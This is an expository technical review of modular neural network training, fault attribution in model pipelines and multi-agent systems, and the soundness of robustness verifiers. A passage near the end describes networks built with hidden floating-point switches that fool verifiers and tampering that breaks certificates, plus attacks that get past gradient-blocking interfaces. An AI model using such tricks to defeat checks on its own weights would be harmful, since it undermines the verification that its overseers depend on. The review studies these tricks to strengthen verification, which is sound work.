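Suppose a photograph of a speed limit sign gives the input 2. Two hidden units each multiply it by a weight of 0.5, and the "speed limit" score is the sum of their outputs, $1 + 1 = 2$. The target is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, so the error signal at the score is $2 - 3 = -1$ and each weight's gradient is $-1 \times 2 = -2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training raises both weights to 0.7 and the score to 2.8. If the developer blocks the error signal to the first unit, its weight stays at 0.5 while the second rises to 0.7, and the score becomes $1 + 1.4 = 2.4$. Repeating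 this update moves the second weight towards 1, where the score equals the target of 3.

If the developer then deletes the second unit, the score drops to 1 rather than zero, because the first unit still responds to the photograph with whatever it learned from other data. The mask controls only the weights that lead into a unit, so later layers can still learn from the photograph how to use the first unit's output, unless the developer masks them too.

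In the simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5–9 to the other. A new decoder trained on the second half alone could reconstruct only 5–9, and its output for 0–4 was almost constant. Cloud and colleagues call such a decoder a "certificate", but its failure on 0–4 does not prove that other decoders would fail, just as one failed attack does not prove that other attacks would fail.

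### What deletion removed

Cloud and colleagues also trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to make it unlearn forests. They added neurons to the model, routed selected words from stories about forests and trees to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. For comparison, they trained a model from scratch without the forest stories.

When all the forest stories were labelled, leaving them out of training gave the result that best withstood retraining. When some labels were missing, deleting the extra neurons removed more knowledge of forests than leaving out the labelled stories, but it also made the model worse at ordinary stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute the greater removal to what they call absorption. The labelled stories create useful features in the extra neurons, and the model also uses those features on unlabelled forest stories, so training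 does less to build the same features in the other neurons. Absorption helps with removing knowledge, but it can both help and hinder failure localisation, because a region collects related skills that nobody assigned to it.

A larger experiment used a language model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text. They then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with 20 training steps on two virology documents, and recorded the lowest loss reached. A higher loss means worse predictions.

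| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Virology, not counting the 20 words | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary educational text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and by only 1.69 on virology, so they weren't a self-contained virology module. Virology suffered more than ordinary text only after the repair, when the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next word was about 17% lower than before on virology and 3% lower on ordinary text. The effect extends beyond the 20 words, but it is modest. Two documents also make a weak attack, since someone with access to the weights could retrain the model for much longer.

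Routing worked more cleanly in a toy problem. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid could walk to a good square or a bad one, and the training signal distinguished between them only in some episodes. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the bad square where it was supervised, but walked to nearby bad squares where it wasn't. Cloud and colleagues routed the two behaviours to separate modules, then used only the module for reaching the good square. With supervision for 5% of the squares, this did about as well as other methods with six times as much. It worked because the remaining module could control the agent alone, which they acknowledge won't be true in general.

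### One module per class

Software engineers have developed a different kind of modular training for reusing parts of image classifiers. Each module is the part of the network that recognises one class. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced MwT, a method that attaches a small extra network to each convolutional layer to select which of the layer's filters to use for each image. Two penalties encourage it to select the same filters for images of the same class and different filters for images of different classes. After training, each module keeps the filters used for more than 90% of its class's training images.

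MODA, from *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024), compares the units' outputs directly, so it needs no extra networks. Suppose three units output $(3, 0, 1)$ for one stop sign, $(2, 0, 1)$ for another and $(0, 2, 1)$ for a speed limit sign. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It is 0.99 between the two stop signs and 0.14 between the first stop sign and the speed limit sign, all from the third unit. MODA's training rewards similarity within a class and penalises it between classes. A further penalty pushes weak outputs to zero, so fewer units are active for each class.

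Qi and colleagues tested MwT on VGG16 and ResNet18 with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Average accuracy was 93.3%, against 94.3% for ordinary training. Each module kept about a fifth of the filters. Ngo and colleagues then compared both methods on more networks and harder data. The last two columns of their results below are percentages of the whole network's weights.

| Network and data | Ordinary accuracy | MwT accuracy | MODA accuracy | Size of a MODA module | Overlap of two MODA modules |
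|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 90.6% | 91.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| ResNet18, 100 random ImageNet classes | 85.6% | 77.5% | 85.3% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| MobileNet, 100 random ImageNet classes | 85.3% | 23.5% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 79.8% |

MODA is usually more accurate than MwT, and often as accurate as ordinary training. MwT's worst result, on MobileNet, may be due more to its settings than to the idea behind it. Its accuracy over three runs had a mean of 23.5% and a standard deviation of 39 points, which would result from one run at about 68% and two that learned nothing. Ngo and colleagues used MwT's default settings, while Qi and colleagues had tuned its penalties for each network and dataset.

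MODA's overlap figures make its modules look more separate than they are. On CIFAR-10, two VGG16 modules share only 1.4% of the network's weights, but each module contains only 2.7% of them, so a module shares about half its weights with a typical other module. On the ImageNet classes, each ResNet18 module is almost the whole network, so MODA has barely divided it. This may be why MODA's accuracy there is close to that of ordinary training.

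MwT's modules overlap by 50.5% on the same VGG16 network, mostly because MwT divides only the convolutional layers and copies the later, fully connected layers into every module. MODA's modules overlap mostly in the early layers. Any two share over 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers and under 0.15% in the last three. This sharing is natural because every class needs edges and textures, but it limits how well the modules can contain a failure. An adversarial change that corrupts the early features reaches all ten modules, and if several classes fail together, the fault may lie in weights they all share.

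Ngo and colleagues also built classifiers for subsets of the classes by joining the relevant modules. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, average accuracy without fine-tuning was 94.5% for MODA, 47.9% for MwT and 95.2% for the ordinary network. Qi and colleagues designed MwT's modules to be fine-tuned for a few rounds after joining, which reduced the average loss to less than one percentage point of accuracy. MODA's modules can therefore be recombined as they are, whereas MwT's need fine-tuning, which would invalidate any certificate for the old weights.

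### Replacing a weak module

If modules allow an engineer to repair a network, replacing the module for a badly recognised class should improve recognition of that class without affecting the others. Qi and colleagues didn't test this, but Ngo and colleagues tested it by comparing MODA's replacement method with that of CNNSplitter, an older system that divides networks after training.

The MODA experiments used weak networks made by training LeNet-5 on a tenth of the data, or for only ten passes through it. Each experiment took a module for one class from a strong VGG16 or ResNet18, ran it next to the weak network, and used its score for that class in place of the weak network's own. Because the two networks' scores may be on different scales, MODA adds a small calibration layer that learns to adjust them. MODA trains only this layer, for three to five passes through the weak network's data.

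The replaced class improved in 38 of 40 cases. Ngo and colleagues report an average gain of 12.0 percentage points, but this covers only CIFAR-10. The average gain was 3.0 points on the house numbers and 7.5 points over all 40 cases. The other classes changed little when the weak network had too little data. When it had too little training, they improved by 6.8 points on average on CIFAR-10, mainly because the network stopped confusing their images with the replaced class.

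CNNSplitter's method inserted the same modules but raised the accuracy of the replaced class by only about 0.6 points on average on CIFAR-10. Most of the benefit therefore depends on calibrating the scale of a module's output to match the rest of the system.

This is evidence that engineers can improve one class without retraining everything, but it is weaker evidence that they can repair a fault. The researchers knew in advance which class to improve, and they had made the whole network weak, so there was no faulty part to find. A stronger test would plant a fault in one module and check whether engineers can find it. The old network also keeps computing everything it did before, and only its score for one class is overridden. The calibration layer adjusts all the scores, so even the classes that the engineers didn't touch would need new certificates.

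### Groups that compete for inputs

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) let the modules' specialities emerge during training. They divide a layer's units into groups and measure the strength of each group's response by the length of its output vector. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays active, and the others output zero.

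Left alone, this contest tends to collapse. A group that responds slightly more strongly receives more images, learns more from them and responds more strongly still, until it handles everything. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore turn the strengths into probabilities $q(x)$ over the groups and add to the loss

$$\text{average of } H(q(x)) \;-\; H(\bar q),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of $q(x)$ over a batch of images and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The loss is low if each image clearly prefers one group but the images as a whole use all the groups.

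Suppose the network gives the first of two groups a probability of 0.9 for each stop sign, and the second group 0.9 for each speed limit sign. The entropy for each image is 0.33. Over equal numbers of both signs, the average probability of each group is 0.5, giving an entropy of 0.69, so the loss is −0.37. If the first group had a probability of 0.9 for every sign, both entropies would be 0.33 and the loss would be 0. This loss doesn't use the labels, so any match between groups and classes comes from the images and the ordinary classification loss.

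On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the ordinary network's. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. This is better specialisation than Golechha and colleagues obtained with their clusterability loss, which penalises weights. In Rossigneux and Haroun's own comparison, that loss reduced accuracy and didn't produce meaningful specialities.

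The most useful finding for modular verification comes from comparing sparse training with a "dense" control, which has the same incentives but keeps all the groups active until training ends. In the control, the groups still come to respond to different classes, but each one relies on the others to produce the right label. In sparse training, a group has to work without the rest of its layer from the start, so it still works when the others are off. A map of which group responds to which class would look modular in both cases. An engineer who wants to test or replace a group separately needs to know that it works alone, which only sparse training encourages. Even then, the group is independent only within its layer, because all the groups share the convolutional layers before it and the final classifier after it.

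Sparse selection also creates a problem for certificates. Suppose two groups respond to a photograph with almost equal strengths of about 2. A tiny change to the photograph can switch which group wins, and the layer's output then jumps by $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$, however small the change was. The layer therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the product rule for chains of modules doesn't apply to it. A verifier would have to prove that the same group wins for every change within the budget, or check every group that could win. The cascades of Wong and colleagues failed at a similar switch.

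### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Noise during training can also separate a network into modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained small networks on a task with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depends on only one input. A network can solve this task with four separate channels, but ordinary training usually finds a solution that mixes the inputs in the early layers and separates them again later.

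Random noise was added to the hidden units, with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, where $h$ is the unit's output. With $\alpha = 0$, every unit got the same amount of noise, and no modules formed. With $\alpha = 1$ or $2$, units with larger $|h|$ got more noise, and the networks separated into four channels.

For a network with one hidden layer, the expected increase in squared error is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, |h_j|^{\alpha},$$

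where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $W_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $i$. With $\alpha = 0$ the outputs of the hidden units drop out, and what remains is a standard penalty on large weights, which is the same whether the network mixes its signals or not. With a larger $\alpha$, the penalty falls on units that are both very active and strongly connected. For $\sigma = 0.1$, a weight of 2 and an activity of 3, the cost is 0.04 with $\alpha = 0$ but 0.36 with $\alpha = 2$. Networks can reduce it by having units respond to fewer inputs. Qian and colleagues found that adding a penalty of this form to the loss produces modules without any actual noise.

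The result has several limits. The effect disappeared in a network without ReLU-like functions. Stronger noise gave clearer modules but larger errors. The number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of separate subtasks. Computing four independent functions is also a much more modular problem than recognising photographs.

Qian and colleagues report that networks with modules built in beforehand withstand noise better. This is weak evidence that they resist adversarial examples, because random changes mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose changes that all push the output the same way. Suppose a score adds or subtracts each of the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph. If each value moves up or down at random by 8/255, the score typically moves by about $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.7$. An attacker who picks the direction of every change can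 move it by $3072 \times 8/255 \approx 96$, 55 times as far, without changing any value by more than 8/255.

The separation between channels could protect against an attacker more than the tolerance to noise does. If every weight between two channels is exactly zero, no change to one channel's input, random or deliberate, can affect the other's output. Small weights usually remain after training, but an engineer could set them to zero and measure the accuracy again. This would contain a fault or attack in a system whose channels have separate inputs, such as two independent sensors. It would help the sign classifier much less, because every module receives the same photograph.

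## Studies of fault finding in systems of several networks

Researchers have studied fault finding mainly in pipelines of separate models, where each model passes readable values such as bounding boxes, words or messages to the next. The experiments that replaced modules inside one network didn't test it. The pipeline studies help show what fault finding is possible when models are separated by readable interfaces, but they can't show whether a way of training a single network makes faults inside it easier to find.

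### Counting broken rules

Suppose a detector finds traffic signs in street photographs and passes a cropped image of each sign to a classifier, which reads it. An engineer has no correct answers for these photographs, so she adds artificial fog and checks whether the outputs stay the same. The detector's box in the foggy photograph must overlap its original box by more than 90%, and the classifier's label must not change. At least one module breaks its rule in each of 100 failed tests. The detector breaks its rule in 80 of them and the classifier in 40, so both do in 20. If the engineer divides the blame in proportion to these counts, the detector gets two thirds (80/120) and the classifier one third.

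But bad crops from the detector might have caused all 40 of the classifier's errors. In the 20 tests where both modules broke their rules, a misplaced box may have cut off part of the sign. In the other 20, the box may have moved too little to break the detector's rule. If a box 100 pixels wide slides sideways by 5 pixels, the old and new boxes share 95 of the 105 columns they cover together, an overlap of 90.5%. This satisfies the detector's rule, but the missing strip may contain the edge of a digit. The classifier would then be the only module to break its rule, although it reads every complete sign correctly.

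A classifier that does poorly on foggy photographs would produce the same counts. The engineer has to intervene to tell the two explanations apart. She could crop the foggy photographs to the original boxes, run the classifier on the crops and see whether the 40 errors disappear.

### SETA

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, built a tool that does this kind of counting. For each module, an engineer writes consistency rules that compare the module's output on an original input with its output on an altered copy. These rules, which software testers call metamorphic relations, are useful in the middle of a pipeline, where engineers rarely have correct answers to compare with.

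The main test was on a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. A small detector finds objects along the track, and certain objects trigger one of five classifiers, such as one that reads speed signs. In the altered photograph, the detector must not find any object it didn't find in the original. The boxes it still finds must overlap the original ones by more than 90% and keep the same labels, and it must not trigger any additional classifiers. A classifier only has to give the same label for both photographs.

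SETA records an execution trace of each run, which lists the modules that ran, what each received and produced, and which module it called next. It then lines up the two traces and checks the rules. If any module breaks a rule, the test counts as a system failure. For module $i$, the tool computes

$$F_i = \frac{\text{failures in which module } i \text{ broke a rule}}{\text{all failures}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j F_j}.$$

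In the traffic sign example, $F$ is 0.8 for the detector and 0.4 for the classifier, and the blame scores $\alpha$ are two thirds and one third.

These scores are less informative than they look because every broken rule is defined as a system failure. The number of failures cancels out of $\alpha_i$, which leaves the module's share of all the broken rules, so the score can't distinguish a deviation that spoiled the final output from a harmless one. If a box overlaps the original by only 88% but the classifier still reads the speed limit correctly, the score attributes a system failure to the detector.

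Another problem with the printed algorithm is that, in every failure, it also adds one to the count of any module that ran in only one of the two runs. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the speed-sign classifier has nothing to classify and doesn't run, so its count goes up. The detector's count doesn't go up for the missed sign, because its rules allow it to miss objects. On a railway, a missed sign or signal is probably the error that matters most.

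### Checking the published scores

Chowdhury and D'Souza altered railway photographs with simulated weather, blur and noise, and listed blame scores for ten kinds of alteration. Only two of the five classifiers ever ran.

| Alteration | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
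| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

By the formula, the scores for each alteration should add up to 1, but none of the ten sets does. They can't be the unnormalised $F_i$ either. The $F_i$ would add up to at least 1, because every failure includes at least one broken rule, but nine of the ten sums are below 1. The scores may be shares of all tests, including those without a failure. If so, the detector was the least consistent module under every alteration, which is useful to know but doesn't show which module caused the others' errors.

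They also tested SETA on CIFAR-10 with an ensemble of three classifiers. SETA estimated each classifier's accuracy from how often its output stayed consistent.

| Classifier | Accuracy estimated by SETA | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
| Custom CNN | 81.33% | 80.00% |

The estimates are within two points of the measured values. The paper reports that the tool identified the custom CNN as the worst classifier, but VGG16's measured accuracy is 0.16 points lower. The two are nearly tied, but the check still doesn't show that the tool found the weakest module.

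Even a correct ranking would have been weak evidence. The three classifiers work in parallel, so an error in one can't spread to another. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores measure correlation, not causation. They also didn't plant a fault in a known module to see whether the tool would find it.

### Repairing one component at a time

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) did intervene on a system, one that writes captions for photographs in three stages. A visual detector with a vocabulary of 1,000 words lists those that fit the photograph. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, turns the listed words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then picks the caption that fits the photograph best.

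Paid online workers corrected the output of one component for 1,000 photographs, which simulated a better component without anyone having to build it. The rest of the system ran on the corrected values, and workers then rated the new captions.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

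The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Paying workers $1,850 to repair all three components showed that it would not, which seems cheap compared with spending months on the wrong component.

Some repairs made captions worse because the later components had come to depend on the detector's mistakes. Correcting only the objects in the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. The language model couldn't fit some of the correct activities into a sensible sentence and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, workers correctly removed "computer" from the list for a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses, so the new caption described a person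 instead.

These results show where a repair would help most, which may not be where the fault is. The reranker's output is the final caption, and the workers who corrected it could see the photograph and choose among the ten best candidates, so they could avoid mistakes made by the detector and the language model. Similarly, a person who relabelled the traffic signs by hand would correct all 40 of the classifier's errors even if bad crops had caused every one. Repairing the detector and rerunning the classifier is a better test of cause, because the classifier stays the same.

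The method works only if people can read and correct the values at the interfaces, as they can with a list of words.

### Improvements that make a system worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that improving a module's score on its own test can make the whole system worse, even after an engineer retrains every later module to suit the improved one. They call this a self-defeating improvement.

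One cause is that two modules' errors may complement each other. Suppose two classifiers each classify 50 stop signs and 50 yield signs, and a third module computes the final label from their outputs. Both classifiers label every yield sign correctly, but the first mislabels 10 stop signs and the second mislabels 10 different ones. Each classifier is 90% accurate, but the third module can label all 100 signs correctly by outputting "stop" whenever either classifier does.

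Now an engineer replaces the first classifier, which was 90% accurate, with one that is 95% accurate. The new classifier misses only 5 stop signs, all of them among the 10 that the second classifier misses. Both classifiers output "yield" for those 5 signs, as they do for real yield signs, so no retraining of the third module can separate them. The system's accuracy therefore falls from 100% to at most 95%, even though the first module has improved.

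Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. Its first model compares the images from two cameras and estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between them. Depth is a constant divided by the disparity. If the constant is 400, a car with a disparity of 40 pixels is 10 metres away and one with a disparity of 8 pixels is 50 metres away. If the model underestimates both disparities by one pixel, the near car appears at 10.3 metres and the far one at 57.1 metres, so the same error in pixels is about 28 times as large in metres for the far car.

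They trained the original model to reduce errors in depth, which heavily penalises mistakes about distant objects. They trained its replacement to reduce errors in disparity, and they judged both models by disparity. The replacement counted as an improvement because the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. It was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the data are fairly far away. After retraining, the car detector's average precision (a score out of 100 for finding objects without false alarms) fell from 39.91 to 38.75. With the true depths it reached 68.06, so better depth estimates can improve detection a great deal if they are more accurate at the distances where most cars are.

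The result for pedestrians is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues scored pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better, yet one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. They suspected that distant pedestrians in the training data had become noisier, making it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed those pedestrians, the detector scored 34.20 with the new depth model and 30.53 with the old one. But it had scored 34.42 with the old model and all the training data, so the change only returned it to about its original score. A second detector did improve, scoring 46.14 with the new depth model, compared with 44.10 at best with the old one.

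It would be hard to say which module was at fault in this system, because the new depth model had passed its test and the detectors had been retrained in the usual way. The problem lay in the test, which averaged the depth error over all distances. A contract that limited the error at each distance would probably have exposed the problem with cars before the engineers swapped the models.

### Which agent failed, and when

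Pipelines of language models have the most readable interfaces, because the modules write to each other in plain language. Each module is an agent, a language model with its own role and tools, and a team of agents takes turns working on a task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such teams in a benchmark called Who&When. The aim is to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which they define as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

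Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures. They judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the teams. Before discussing the labels, each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own, so the reference answers are partly a matter of opinion.

In 2025, the best method for finding the agent at fault gave the whole log to a language model, GPT-4o, at once and was right in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the step at fault showed the model the log one step at a time and was right in only 14.2% of cases. Methods improved a lot in 2026.

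The step where a failure becomes visible may only have inherited an earlier error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called EMFA, which starts from the final wrong answer and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges which of up to four candidate steps, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

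*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses handovers between agents and repeated names and numbers to select the steps that a language model should examine closely. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter called DuoTrace on successful runs. The filter picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps and passes them, with their neighbours, to an existing method called CORRECT. The figures for EMFA are averages of its results on the benchmark's two groups of teams, weighted by group size.

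| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 2025 methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| EMFA | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% |

The best methods now find the exact step about half the time, although the comparison is rough because the methods use different language models and only some receive the correct answer to the task. Accuracy is much lower on long logs. On another benchmark, whose logs average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' best result was 23.6% for finding the exact step and 36.2% for coming within five steps of it.

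So a readable interface doesn't make failures easy to localise. In the stop sign pipeline, an engineer could compare the word "circle" with the photograph and see the mistake. In a long exchange between agents, many messages contain mistakes, but later agents correct some of these mistakes and others don't affect the result.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Scores can be much higher when researchers plant the errors themselves. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words in each step. It found the exact faulty step in 90.9% of failures in Who&When Pro, a benchmark with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of natural failures in another benchmark.

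Part of the reason is that planted errors leave traces in the text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a classifier that sees only one step's reasoning at a time finds the planted error in 95–100% of runs from two of the agent systems. In one of these systems, planting the error also removed all the reasoning after it, so always choosing the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Anyone who tests a modular network by planting a fault in one module therefore has to make it resemble the faults that training produces. Otherwise, a fault-finding method may learn only to recognise signs of the planting.

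Shortcuts also work on natural failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67–96% of the time on the data they tested. Many agents fail by giving up before the task is done, and by convention such failures are labelled near the end of the run. In their own collection of 596 failures, replaying the actions confirmed only 66 with a decisive step, after which the goal was out of reach. On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

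### Replaying a failure with one action changed

Canale and Soulis (2026) use no labels in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. After a failed run, a language model chooses one step and a replacement action. The simulator restores the exact state before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent continues the run from there five times.

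An agent might succeed on a second attempt even without a new action, so they also replay its original action five times from the same point as a control. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and in one of five with the old one, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points, although its lead over the others was not statistically significant. Forcing one strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so choosing the last step, a shortcut that works on labelled benchmarks, doesn't work here.

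This is the same idea as Nushi and colleagues' repairs, with a control added, and it has the same limitation. Any change that makes the run succeed scores well, even if an earlier mistake caused the failure. Changing one step at a time can also miss failures that need two corrections together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this by dividing the credit among steps that interact.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a norm that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should rerun it with that thing removed or replaced, or use an estimator that such reruns have validated. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, because the user can't control their randomness. Exact replay is much easier for a pipeline of image networks, which normally give the same output for the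 same input. An engineer can store the values at each interface, replace one of them and rerun everything after it.

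## What evidence a robustness claim for a modular design needs

A system can be fragile even when each of its modules does well in tests, so a robustness claim needs evidence about both the modules and the whole system. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda, the US National Academies ask developers to produce test evidence for components and for integrated systems. They note that most machine learning researchers evaluate only components, usually on accuracy alone. Zheng and colleagues add that a proof about one component supports a claim about the system only if engineers also justify the proof's assumptions and the interfaces around the component. Neither document is a standard or sets a pass mark.

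The proof comes first, because an unsound rule of combination invalidates every certificate that depends on it.

### A sound rule and a correct verifier

The proof must derive the claim about the whole system from the modules' guarantees and cover any step that chooses between modules. Without such a proof, an engineer may conclude that a system is certified because all its parts are, which was the mistake with Wong and colleagues' cascades.

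The proof also has to apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because the computer can't store $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. In double precision the same sum gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built this sum into a classifier of handwritten digits as a hidden switch. One version was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed a switch of this kind when it reacted to a precision other than the verifier's own.

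Another switch reacted to the order of additions, which depends on the hardware and software. On one graphics processor, the network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. Every verifier detected that switch but missed a harder version, which none of the tested environments triggered.

Rounding can invalidate certificates even when the certifier computes exactly and has been formally proved correct. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tampered with an MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, so the certificates stayed the same, but it made the rounding errors in single precision about a million times larger. The tampered network was still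 98.33% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found altered versions of 24 certified images that were within the perturbation budget but got a different label. The same method broke 370 certificates (7.9%) on CIFAR-10.

Murray found no such images for the untampered networks at their usual budgets. The danger therefore comes mainly from someone who controls the weights, such as the supplier of a ready-made module. Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.40, the Lipschitz constant of that lead is 1.2 and the budget is 0.3. With exact arithmetic, the label can be certified, because the lead can fall by at most 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. If rounding could shift the comparison by another 0.05, the total possible loss is 0.41, which exceeds the lead, so the sound answer is "unknown".

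Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks and ran four verifiers on them. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and an older version of Marabou each "proved" that some of these networks were robust. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library for computing bounds. The library treated every layer that averages small windows of an image as if each window started where the previous one ended, so its bounds were wrong for any other spacing. The developers have fixed the bug, but before then an engineer who cross-checked one of these two verifiers against the other would have seen them agree on a false proof.

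The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months.

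The competition can also miss false proofs, since it usually detects one only if another tool finds a counterexample. The entrant SobolBox tests sampled inputs instead of computing guaranteed bounds, and its developer acknowledges that its positive results are unsound. It claimed to have proved 204 properties and received only two penalties in the whole track. Something similar may affect the results for vision transformers. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in that set, and they turned out to be unsound. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the overall winner. ACT may be right, but the set's proposers had removed the problems for which attacks found counterexamples, so the competition provides little check on ACT's proofs.

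Tests with known answers are better. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) build networks whose robustness follows from a short argument. One of their designs uses the difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, which is never negative. If $s$ lies between −2 and 2, a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets $[0, 3]$ and $[0, 2]$, and can only conclude that the difference is at least −2. Their tests exposed problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers. Anyone who proposes a new rule of combination could use planted counterexamples to check whether the rule certifies something false, and provably robust networks to measure how much precision it loses.

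### Attacks by someone who knows the design

Certificates usually cover only some of the test inputs, so developers also attack the system. They may then wrongly conclude that it is robust because a standard attack failed.

Most strong attacks use the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Many modular designs block the gradient at an interface between modules. Suppose the shape network for traffic signs gives a probability of 0.62 that a sign is an octagon, rounds it to 0.6 and passes it on, and the label network outputs "stop" for any value of 0.5 or more. A tiny change to the photograph leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the gradient is zero. The attack then cannot work out how to change the pixels, and the system looks robust. An attacker who knows the design can leave out the rounding when computing the gradient and use the result to push the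 probability down to 0.44. When the real system runs on the altered photograph, it rounds this to 0.4 and the label changes. Interfaces that pass words or labels also block gradients, as does a step that keeps only the strongest group of units.

An attack can also fail because the gradient it uses is present but misleading. Lin and Sengupta's locally trained networks looked robust for this reason until the attacks used the finished network's true gradients.

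A few checks can reveal a broken attack. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey image, so no classifier can be more than 10% accurate on ten equally common classes. If the measured accuracy stays well above that, the attack is broken. The gradient attack may also be broken if a random search beats it. Developers can also plant a known counterexample and see whether the attack finds it. Zhou and colleagues trace this approach to 2022 work by Zimmermann and colleagues.

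The attack should target the system's final output and use everything the attacker could know, including the rules for choosing between modules. Attacking each module separately would miss attacks like the one on the cascades, which changed which member made the decision.

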